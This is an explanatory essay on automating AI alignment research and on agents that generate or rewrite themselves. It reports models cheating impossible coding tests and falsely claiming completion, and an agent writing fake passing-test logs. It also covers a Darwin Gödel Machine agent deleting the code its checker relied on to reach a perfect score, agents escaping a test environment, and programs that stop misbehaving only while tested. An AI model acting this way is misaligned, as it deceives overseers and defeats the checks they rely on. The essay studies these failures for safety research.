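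The trial provides little evidence about large gaps in ability, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on small steps between generations, but it needs many of them. If each generation independently had a 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, ten judgements in a row would all be correct only about 60% of the time.

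### Alignment work that nobody can score

Before the agents started, people had noticed the ten faults, agreed that they were faults and built tests for them, which is much of the work of value specification. The agents only had to find training that raised the scores. The controller that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed similarly needs somebody else to supply a measure of a good agent.

An earlier Anthropic agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), needs less preparation. It starts from one example of bad behaviour, invents related cases, and uses them to build training and test data. It cut one model's sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%. With Llama 3.1, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by only slightly more than 2%, because the agent devoted 85% of the training data to preserving the model's other abilities. The agent still depends on somebody recognising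 the first example as bad.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research also includes many tasks that can't be scored in this way. They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is judging how well a model's honesty in tests predicts its honesty after release. Developers can't safely test this by putting the model where it could do great harm and watching what it does.

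Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose ten research papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Even if every paper reasoned correctly from that assumption, someone who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident that the model is safe. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do.

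An agent can make these mistakes without wanting to deceive anyone. Training with human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would have had much more trouble spotting a plausible but mistaken argument that a model was safe.

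Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make undetected errors too. They base their claim that automated errors will be harder to find mainly on how agents are trained, not on a measured comparison with people. Researchers could test the claim by giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the right answer is known. They could also use tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and see whether a method of supervision helps the non-experts reach the experts' verdict.

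Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They chose measurable faults partly so that they could use a benchmark to determine whether a fix worked. But the people who choose the benchmarks still need some fuzzy judgement to decide whether a high score means a model will behave well.

Some failures might also take much longer to test. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked on a project for two days could take two days or more to test each time. Five agents working for 48 hours could make five attempts, instead of the 150 or more they usually made. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

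### Whether an aligner passes on its own values

An aligner with bad values could affect its successor by choosing the training examples. Suppose the green-seeker from the maze example designed the mazes for the next agent. It would have no reason to include a blue exit, and people who saw the successor reach every exit would notice nothing wrong.

A model may also pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them, and asked the student about its favourite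 animal. Students often named the teacher's favourite, although the training data never mentioned animals. The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so that both start from the same weights.

This could matter for a system that generates training data for a modified copy of itself, because people who read the data would find nothing to object to. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on a common, inexpensive form of training called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

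W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are small matrices that training adjusts. Their rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α controls the correction's size. When the teacher model preferred wolves, the student named wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Without the training, it named them in 8.9% of answers. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

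The student also had to see similar text during training and testing. Nief and colleagues had trained the rank-32 student with an opening instruction that called it Qwen, the model's real name. When they left the instruction out of the test, the student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Most of the effect came from what the trained correction did at the word "Qwen". Other follow-up work found that the trait passes through the few places where the teacher chose a different number than the student would have, and that excluding those places from training removes the effect.

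Given these results, subliminal learning is an unreliable way for a model to pass on its values, at least in the open models that Nief and colleagues studied. The results don't settle whether it is also unreliable in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in several OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service adjusts them. Later researchers have also transferred traits more consistently by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it. A preference for an animal is also much simpler than a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

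In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude had little opportunity to pass its own values to the small models it was aligning. Claude and the small models came from different developers, and the agents weren't allowed to train on text from Claude. About 74% of the methods used the small model's own outputs instead. This avoids copying Claude's values, but some training of this kind can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

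### Slowing down or asking for evidence first

Automated alignment may not keep pace with automated development, so another option is to slow development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

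The statement calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, which is compatible with continuing at full speed for now. Pachocki went further in September, when he urged companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

The signatories want government help because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks falling behind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and called for a system that would let companies in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

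Another difficulty is that restricting one model may reduce the immediate danger without slowing research much. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its most capable model, Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by another 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, whose use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. An agreement on pace would therefore probably also have to cover what companies do with the computing power they free up.

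A less drastic option is to make each stage of development conditional on evidence. In other industries, developers often have to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies could require one before continuing a training run as well as before releasing a model. The break-ins happened during an evaluation, before any release, so a check only at release would have come too late. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

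Safety cases raise the same problem of who assembles the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues count a safety case as a kind of overall safety assessment, so their example of ten papers that share an assumption applies directly. If automated researchers write most of the case, requiring one could give people false confidence. The requirement would work better if developers could halt a run while outsiders checked the argument, even if the delay let a competitor catch up.

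### Clune's reasons for going ahead

In 2019, Clune argued for working on AI-generating algorithms despite their dangers, partly because they might reach general AI sooner. He also expected useful results long before then, because methods that automatically find good architectures, learning algorithms or training environments are valuable for much less ambitious tasks, and researchers who build AI by hand could borrow them. He therefore thought the attempt would be worthwhile even if nobody ever generated a general AI.

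He was also curious about what such a process would create. A generated intelligence might be so alien that people couldn't communicate with it at first, though he thought they could learn to understand each other. The human mind is only one example of an intelligent being, and studying several generated ones would show what kinds are possible.

These are good reasons to study the components, but weaker reasons to start the runaway process that Clune himself considered the greatest danger. Automatic architecture search and the design of agents by language models have both been useful without it. Speed is an advantage only if people can align the resulting systems, and Clune's argument conflicts most directly with the call to pace automated development on this point. He left the question of whether anyone should create general AI at all to work devoted to it.

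## How closely an agent's goals follow what the search rewarded

If a generated agent reliably pursues whatever raised its score, people can concentrate on choosing a good scoring rule. But even a perfect rule isn't enough if the agent often pursues something that was only correlated with the score, because people then also have to find out what it is pursuing. The evidence on how closely goals follow the score comes from biology, small experiments and a growing number of accidents.

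### People and what evolution rewarded

People act on the desires that evolution gave them, such as those for sex and sweet food, instead of trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that optimising an agent from outside, "even on a very exact, very simple loss function", doesn't make the agent itself optimise for the same thing. A commenter on Quintin Pope's essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* quotes this passage from Yudkowsky.

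*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's measure, which it takes to be the number of copies of their genes. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up.) The post estimates that humans score over 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. It also argues that if intelligence usually broke the link between desires and reproduction, we should find traces of clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants.

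Commenters object that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a new gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours, but also reduces everyone's number of offspring in proportion to how common it is, by 20% once everyone has it. The gene spreads because carriers always have more offspring than their neighbours. If each individual left one descendant before, each leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 once everyone has the gene, so the population shrinks by 16% a generation. By the standard of relative frequency, people who could raise more children and choose not to are knowingly failing to do what selection favours.

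The success argument is about results, so it can't show that people's goals match what evolution rewarded. It does show that an agent with different goals can score very well for a long time. That is reassuring if only the score matters, but it also means that a high score can't be relied on to reveal an agent's goals. Humans are also a single case, and the post acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone badly enough.

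*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness was never the target. It concludes that if the comparison with evolution holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what the search selected them for. But one could equally say that the search in the maze example selected an agent for seeking green things, which it does. Redescribing the result this way removes the mismatch, but the people who ran the search still don't have an agent that looks for exits.

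### Learning within one lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison because evolution shaped people's behaviour only indirectly. It changed the genes that build a brain and its reward circuits, and each brain then learned from its own experience. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. So an ancestral human and a person alive today each learned from scratch in a different environment, unlike a single learner trained in one environment and then released into another.

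Someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it, as their reward circuits responded to every spoonful. The parallel in AI would be a system that does something bad after its developers have repeatedly rewarded that behavior, and the developers could stop rewarding it. Pope concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to behave very differently after training than they did during it.

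A commenter on his longer essay replies that developers can only withhold rewards for actions that come up in training, and that an AI in an unfamiliar world may find new actions, as people found ice cream. Another commenter argues that human values don't match the human reward system even within one lifetime, and that this has happened billions of times. If so, using lifetime learning instead of evolution as the comparison doesn't remove the mismatch.

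Pope also thinks that once we understand why evolution turned out as it did, and know that the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", since the same rule would rule out almost every argument from historical comparison. The disagreement matters less for generated agents than for ordinary ones, because the cause is present in some generating processes.

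### Which of the two a generating process resembles

*One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that developers can choose an AI's training data and what to reward, while evolution could do neither. The post therefore compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research rather than to a single training run. A generating process automates part of that field, so the comparison may fit better as people hand over more of the design, though how well it fits depends on what the search changes.

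| Process | What the outer search changes | What then shapes the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Genes for a brain and its reward circuits | A lifetime of learning, with no intervention |
| POET | Obstacle courses | Training on a reward formula that people wrote |
| Meta Agent Search | Code around a fixed language model | The model's earlier training, and its instructions |
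| *Habitats* | Reward functions | Training on those rewards |

Pope says that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose inner objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer search gets, and leave it to run without supervision. He considers this absurd as engineering. In one well-known method of meta-learning, the inner learner used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later researchers found they could remove nearly all of the inner learner's computation with about the same performance.

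*Habitats* meets the first condition, since no person writes the objectives, but falls far short of the second. Neither condition applies to Meta Agent Search, because it has no inner learner. The closest match to evolution would be a search that designs learners which keep learning for a long time after release. A robot vacuum selected by a one-hour test might learn in someone's home for an hour a day over five years, or 1,825 hours. A ratio of 1,825 to one is far below a billion to one, but most of what shapes the vacuum's behaviour would still come after the search.

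Pope thinks a system's architecture has little effect on its values, whereas its training data has a lot. He also worries that systems which keep refining their own training data could drift away from values compatible with ours. If he is right, then among Clune's three pillars, the search for better architectures poses fairly little risk to an agent's values, and the generation of environments needs closer scrutiny.

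### Breeding for temperament

Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, in a 40-year experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues cite from a 1999 account. The breeders could act only on genes, as evolution does, and each cub still had to learn about people for itself. The foxes are a useful counterexample to pessimism about evolution because they show that selection can shape a disposition even when there is an inner learner.

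Unlike the breeders, who selected for tameness directly, evolution had little opportunity to select for a desire to spread one's genes. As long as sex reliably led to children, selection could hardly favor a desire for descendants over a desire for sex, just as the maze process couldn't favor exit-seekers over green-seekers.

The foxes are weaker evidence about goals than about temperament. A tame fox tolerates or likes people, but it doesn't adopt their goals. It also can't work out that a breeder is judging it and act tame until the judging is over, but a capable enough AI agent might do the equivalent.

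### When the best reward is not the score

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what reward a search should give an agent if all that counts is the agent's fitness. Their answer makes it easier to see why a gap would appear even when nothing has gone wrong. The search looks for

r\* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) ],

where r is a reward function, h is the full history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and F scores that history for fitness. The agent never sees F. It sees only r, and learns to get as much of it as it can.

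In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with barriers. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change from one agent's world to the next. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for only one step. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it's thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

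Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards its fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, and some agents that got too much reward for quenching their thirst didn't eat often enough.

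The penalty helps because the agent is a limited learner. Drinking leads to reward only after the agent has walked to the food and eaten, so an agent rewarded for food alone has to discover the value of water through a long chain of steps, and it has to start again in every new world. The search can build the usefulness of water into the reward because water is useful in every world, but the agent has to learn where the water is because that varies. In theory, the learning rule these agents used finds the best behaviour for any reward if it has unlimited experience, so the agent shouldn't need the penalty in that case.

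Another result supports this explanation. Even the best reward that was positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, while rewards that could also punish hunger did better. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in an endless task like this one, so the difference presumably comes from how the agents learn. Singh and colleagues suggest that penalties encourage exploration, because actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has already been penalised for.

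The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Two boxes each contained food when closed, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, when doing so did nothing for their fitness, so they already had the skill when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning it then.

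In both experiments, the search selected a reward that differed from the fitness measure because the difference raised fitness. A search that is free to write rewards for limited learners will therefore tend to select proxies, and better optimisation of the score won't necessarily remove them. Some proxies do more harm than others when the world changes. If food had never appeared in the boxes, the same reward would have kept agents opening them for life. But if thirst had stopped interfering with meals, an agent that went on learning would have had no reason to leave the food, because being fed while thirsty earns the highest reward in the table above.

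These worlds are tiny, and Singh and colleagues checked every reward on a fixed list instead of evolving new ones. They also chose the features a reward could depend on, so rewards could involve only familiar things like hunger, thirst and boxes, whereas a search that generates rewards as code isn't limited to features chosen in advance.

### The coin at the end of the level

Singh and colleagues could read their agents' rewards from a table, but people have to infer most trained agents' goals from their behaviour. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. The researchers trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the right end, and rewarded them for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agents still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters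 competently, but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This combination, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but its goal doesn't, is called *goal misgeneralization*. A badly chosen score didn't cause it, because the score rewarded reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted. Pope's reply about ice cream doesn't apply either, because the researchers trained these agents in one environment and tested them in another, with no further learning in between. He says human evolution isn't an example of that situation.

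CoinRun is stronger evidence than evolution that such failures can happen in AI, but weak evidence about how often they do. The researchers built the levels so that two goals would earn the same reward. They also trained small networks from scratch and had no way to tell them what the coin was for. A scaffold that passes the instruction "get the coin" to a language model gives the agent a description of the goal that doesn't depend on where the coin is. The experiment also involved no generating process, so it supports the sceptics' claim that ordinary training has the same problem.

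### An oscillator that became a radio

Accidents are much better documented for the other problem, in which the score itself fails. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, representing the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and come first-hand from the scientists.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search controlled a grid of switches connecting transistors and other components on real hardware, and the researchers measured how each circuit behaved. They left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing, to see whether evolution could find an unconventional way to do it.

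Each circuit earned points for producing any signal, for coming close to the target frequency of 25,000 cycles a second, and for keeping the frequency steady. The points for any signal, even noise, were meant to give the search somewhere to start. The equipment sampled each circuit's output for two milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

The search produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers connected it to an oscilloscope, the frequency jumped about. The circuit's printed tracks were acting as an antenna, and it was amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than generating a wave itself. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to pass the test.

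The researchers had unintentionally rewarded amplification, and they had left computers that emitted signals within range of the circuit. A simulated search could not have found this solution unless the simulation had included the computers. Without computers in the room, the winning circuit would presumably have had nothing to amplify.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the objective from flaws in the environment, and they attribute cases like this one to the environment. The distinction helps developers decide whether to change what they reward or close the loophole. But both kinds of flaw are failures of the explicit incentives, because the score and the test conditions together determine which candidates survive.

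In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It trained on a reward derived from a language model's judgments of progress, but it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it. This gave the agent an apparent success rate of 40%, which was unprecedented.

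In the other account, a system was supposed to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. The first model began adding comments to simple code that listed skills the puzzle didn't need, such as tree traversal. The second model copied these skills into its labels, and the archive filled with mislabelled puzzles. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. OMNI's designers had expected this weakness in language-model judges, and it appeared here without anyone deliberately training the first model to mislead the second.

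### Bad scores and bad goals

Most of these accounts can't show that AI systems develop the wrong goals. The radio circuit had no goals, learned nothing after the search ended, and did just what the search had rewarded. The NetHack agent did learn, but it also did what its score rewarded. Nobody can tell from the training runs whether it would have kept looking for mould after the developers repaired the checker.

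The accounts suggest that behaviour follows the explicit incentives very closely, including the ones people didn't know were there. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, had a sound score but learned a goal other than the intended one. A better checker would fix the NetHack problem but wouldn't help with CoinRun, where the agents needed levels with the coin in other places.

In an older experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, researchers studying evolution among self-copying computer programs wanted to prevent the programs from copying themselves any faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because some programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

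In Hubinger and colleagues' account, deceptive alignment requires an agent to know that it is being selected. These programs didn't know this, but some mutants happened to react to the test inputs by stopping, and the test removed their competitors. A search can therefore produce agents that behave well only under test, even if the agents are far too simple to plan it. Whenever a test looks different from ordinary use, a good result is weaker evidence about the agent than it seems.

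We can't estimate how common this problem is from the collection, because Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising and there is no count of the searches that went as planned. But the problem appears with evolution, reinforcement learning and language models, so changing the type of search is unlikely to be enough to avoid it.

### What a stronger search would do to the gap

The accounts also disagree about stronger searches. Earlier methods had not found the hallucination trick in NetHack, and the researchers guessed that their method found it because it explored the game more deeply. If so, a score that has been safe for years may fail once someone runs a better search on it.

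A case from Minecraft suggests that greater ability can also help. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to make tools, starting from a model that had learned from videos of people playing. A glitch let the agent display an item in its inventory without making it, and the reward program counted the item as made. The agent learned to do this and got stuck, because a crafting table that is only displayed can't be used to make a pickaxe. Agents that started from a model specialising in the first few minutes of play, which was better at basic crafting, avoided this problem. Once an agent can reach the larger rewards that depend on real tools, it loses more reward by using the glitch than it gains.

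To find out which tendency wins, researchers would have to vary the strength of a search while keeping its score fixed, and measure the two kinds of failure separately. Mazes would do. Suppose a sensor at each exit awards the points, and an agent can trigger it by throwing something at it. For each strength of search s, the researchers would take the winning agents from many independent runs and record

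- the incentive gap, D(s) = the share of mazes in which the sensor registers an exit, minus the share in which the agent really leaves, and
- the goal gap, M(s) = the share of altered mazes, with blue exits and green crates, in which the agent goes to the crate first.

They would measure M(s) with further learning switched off. They would count only mazes in which the agent reaches either the crate or the exit, because otherwise an agent that was merely lost would look like one with the wrong goal.

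Suppose a weak search gives D = 2% and M = 50%, and a search with 100 times the computation gives D = 30% and M = 10%. The stronger search would then produce agents that follow the score more faithfully, but the score would be a worse guide, so people should work on better sensors. If D stayed at 2% and M rose to 80%, better sensors would be a waste of money, and the search would need more varied mazes. Singh and colleagues' explanation predicts that M should fall if the agents become better learners, because they need fewer hints, but it doesn't predict what happens if only the outer search improves. The experiment should therefore vary the agents' learning ability and the strength of the outer search separately.

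Ecoffet and colleagues propose parts of such a study. They suggest running open-ended searches under many combinations of selection pressure and environment to see which settings reliably change the outcome. They also suggest training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world, or changing some of the physical constants in POET. A walker that fails under slightly different gravity may only be clumsy, so to reveal an agent's goals, these tests would need situations in which different goals lead to different actions.

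The study would also need a comparison group of agents that people design by hand and train on the same mazes, with the same sensor and total computation. Without that group, even a large goal gap would show only that searches produce agents with the wrong goals, and experiments with CoinRun have already shown that ordinary training can produce them too.

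## Whether safe behaviour survives repeated self-modification

An agent that has the right goal when a search produces it can lose that goal later if it keeps changing its own code, memory or tools. Even if people examined the first version carefully, the version running six months later may be one nobody has examined. A single good inspection is worth a lot if safe behaviour usually survives these changes; otherwise, people have to keep inspecting the agent for as long as it keeps changing.

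### How an approval goes out of date

Sheth and colleagues express the worry as a formula. Let Aₜ′ be the version of the agent at time t′, and let Mₜ be what an observer understands at an earlier time t. The alignment loss, L_align(Mₜ, Aₜ′), measures how far that version falls short of human values in the observer's judgement. The observer certifies the version as aligned if the expected loss is no more than a threshold ε. Certification fails if

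∃ t < t′ < t\* : E[L_align(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] ≤ ε and E[L_align(Mₜ, Aₜ\*)] > ε.

In this failure, one version of an agent passes a safety check and a later version doesn't, so people can conclude little about an agent's descendants from approving it now. Defining the failure doesn't prove that it will happen. Sheth and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness, which doesn't refer to human values.

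Both halves of the formula use the same observer, Mₜ, so the later version fails by standards the observer already had. If a robot vacuum began to knock over vases after its tenth rewrite, the inspector who approved the first version would reject the new one if asked to inspect it. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the later version does a kind of harm that she never thought to check for, so repeating the old inspection would miss it.

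Even rare mistakes add up over many changes. Suppose an agent accepts 80 changes to itself, and each has an independent 1% chance of introducing a harm that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such harm is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and assuming that changes are independent is a big simplification. If one language model writes every change and one set of tests checks them all, the same blind spot can let through many harmful changes in one run and none in another. Even if the average risk stays at 1% per change, the chance of at least one harmful change in a run could be as low as 1%, if all the harmful changes fell in the same few runs, or as high as 80%, if no run had more than one.

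Earlier changes can also affect later ones. A change might weaken the agent's ability to catch its own mistakes, or two changes that are harmless separately might be harmful together. But a later change might also remove an earlier fault. If a faulty agent had a 10% chance of losing its fault at each later change, 55% of agents would still have been harmful at some point in the 80 changes, but only about 9% would be harmful at the end. The lower figure is somewhat reassuring if the harm is a few wrong refunds, but much less so if the agent has deleted something irreplaceable.

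### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in each of its main runs. The original Gödel machine would have had to prove that each change was an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues use tests instead. Their process starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files, and then repeats four steps.

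1. It picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. It uses the logs of the parent's test results to propose one feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The process tests the new agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Every agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

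A later version of the system makes the choice of parent precise. If an agent has a score of α and n working offspring, and the three best agents average α_mid, the agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n).

Suppose α_mid is 0.4. An agent that scores 0.5 and already has three offspring gets a weight of 0.18, while one that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.27, so the lower-scoring agent is more likely to become the next parent. Zhang and colleagues want this because weak agents sometimes lead to strong ones. On one benchmark, two agents in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents. But an agent with a hidden fault also stays in the archive and can pass the fault on to its offspring at any later point.

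The agent can't edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the weights of its language model stay frozen. Within those limits, it went from solving 20.0% to 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% of those in Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. It learned, for example, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The improvements also helped models that the search hadn't used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

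The archive seems to matter here because it lets the search go back and try another branch after a bad change. When Zhang and colleagues made each agent build only on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. Going back protects the search only from faults that lower the score, however. The archive also means that the 80 agents don't form a single line of 80 accepted changes, so the 55% calculation doesn't apply directly to any of them.

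For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and restricted the agent to improving its own code for programming benchmarks. They also monitored the changes, which people can trace through the archive. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but the main search scored agents only for programming. They warn that if a benchmark omits something people care about, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They mention the idea of including a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

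### A perfect score with the fault still there

In one experiment with such a loop, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of running the tool. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes one case in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agent wrote a fake log in which all the tests had passed, then later mistook it for a real one and concluded that its code was correct.

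Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds with a new score that rewarded agents for preventing the model from imitating tool use. Each real use of a tool left a marker in the logs, and a checker looked for copies of these markers in the model's own text, which would show that it was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, after its lineage had tried changes such as deleting imaginary results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes. Against instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, which left the checker with nothing to find but did not fix the underlying fault.

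The researchers had hidden the checker from the agent, and saw more of this cheating when they didn't. But the checker depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. Hiding an evaluator from an agent isn't enough if the agent controls the evidence the evaluator uses. The rule for choosing parents would also have favoured the cheating agent over the more honest one, because the cheating agent scored higher. People discovered the trick by reading the changes, which is much easier with a lineage of two agents than with one of several hundred.

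### Letting the agent change how it changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, which people wrote for programming, to decide what to change. *Hyperagents* (March 2026) makes that procedure editable as well, so the part of the agent that proposes and carries out changes can rewrite itself. In the main experiments, the method of choosing parents, the evaluation method, the tasks and the language models stay fixed. A preliminary experiment let the system modify how it chooses parents.

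Some of what the agents learned about improving themselves carried over to new work. In one experiment, researchers took agents that had evolved to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for robots. They transferred only the part that makes changes and had it build a grader for difficult mathematics. In 50 rounds it raised the score by 0.62 out of 1, while the same part from the original agent typically produced no improvement. The evolved agents had given themselves a way to track their performance and a lasting memory of what had worked. Such transfer helps capability, but unwanted behaviour might carry over in the same way, and a fault in the part that makes changes could affect every later change.

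An entry in one agent's memory also shows that behaviour can change a lot while a score barely changes, so someone who watches only the score can miss it. One version predicted acceptances with 63% accuracy and accepted 25% of the papers. Nine generations later, the agent accepted 53% with 61% accuracy. Two generations after that, it accepted 94% and its accuracy had fallen to 52%, which the agent itself diagnosed as an overcorrection.

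In the paper's safety discussion, the researchers concede that such systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them. They ran their experiments in isolated containers, limited computing resources and publicly logged every change. They also kept the final test questions from the agents, though they note that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. They think these safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable. They see the challenge as balancing the benefits of such systems against how far people are willing to trust them, rather than seeking absolute guarantees. That may be realistic, but people can only strike this balance sensibly if they know how often safe behaviour breaks down, which the experiments didn't measure.

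### Four ways for an agent to get worse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured whether safe behaviour survives self-modification. They use the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and looked for it in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does things).

Researchers tested models whose weights had been updated by training on tasks the models made up themselves. All of the models became less safe on standard benchmarks, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two small models became gradually less safe over 200 steps of this training. An agent that operates a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing websites after training on tasks it had chosen.

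To test changes to memory and workflow, the researchers asked agents to write harmful software before and after the agents had improved themselves at ordinary programming. The memory agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had spent three rounds collecting strategies for fixing software. The workflow agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and an automatic search had rearranged its steps over 20 rounds. The last column gives the result of a simple repair.

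| Agent and measure | Before | After | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out the harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

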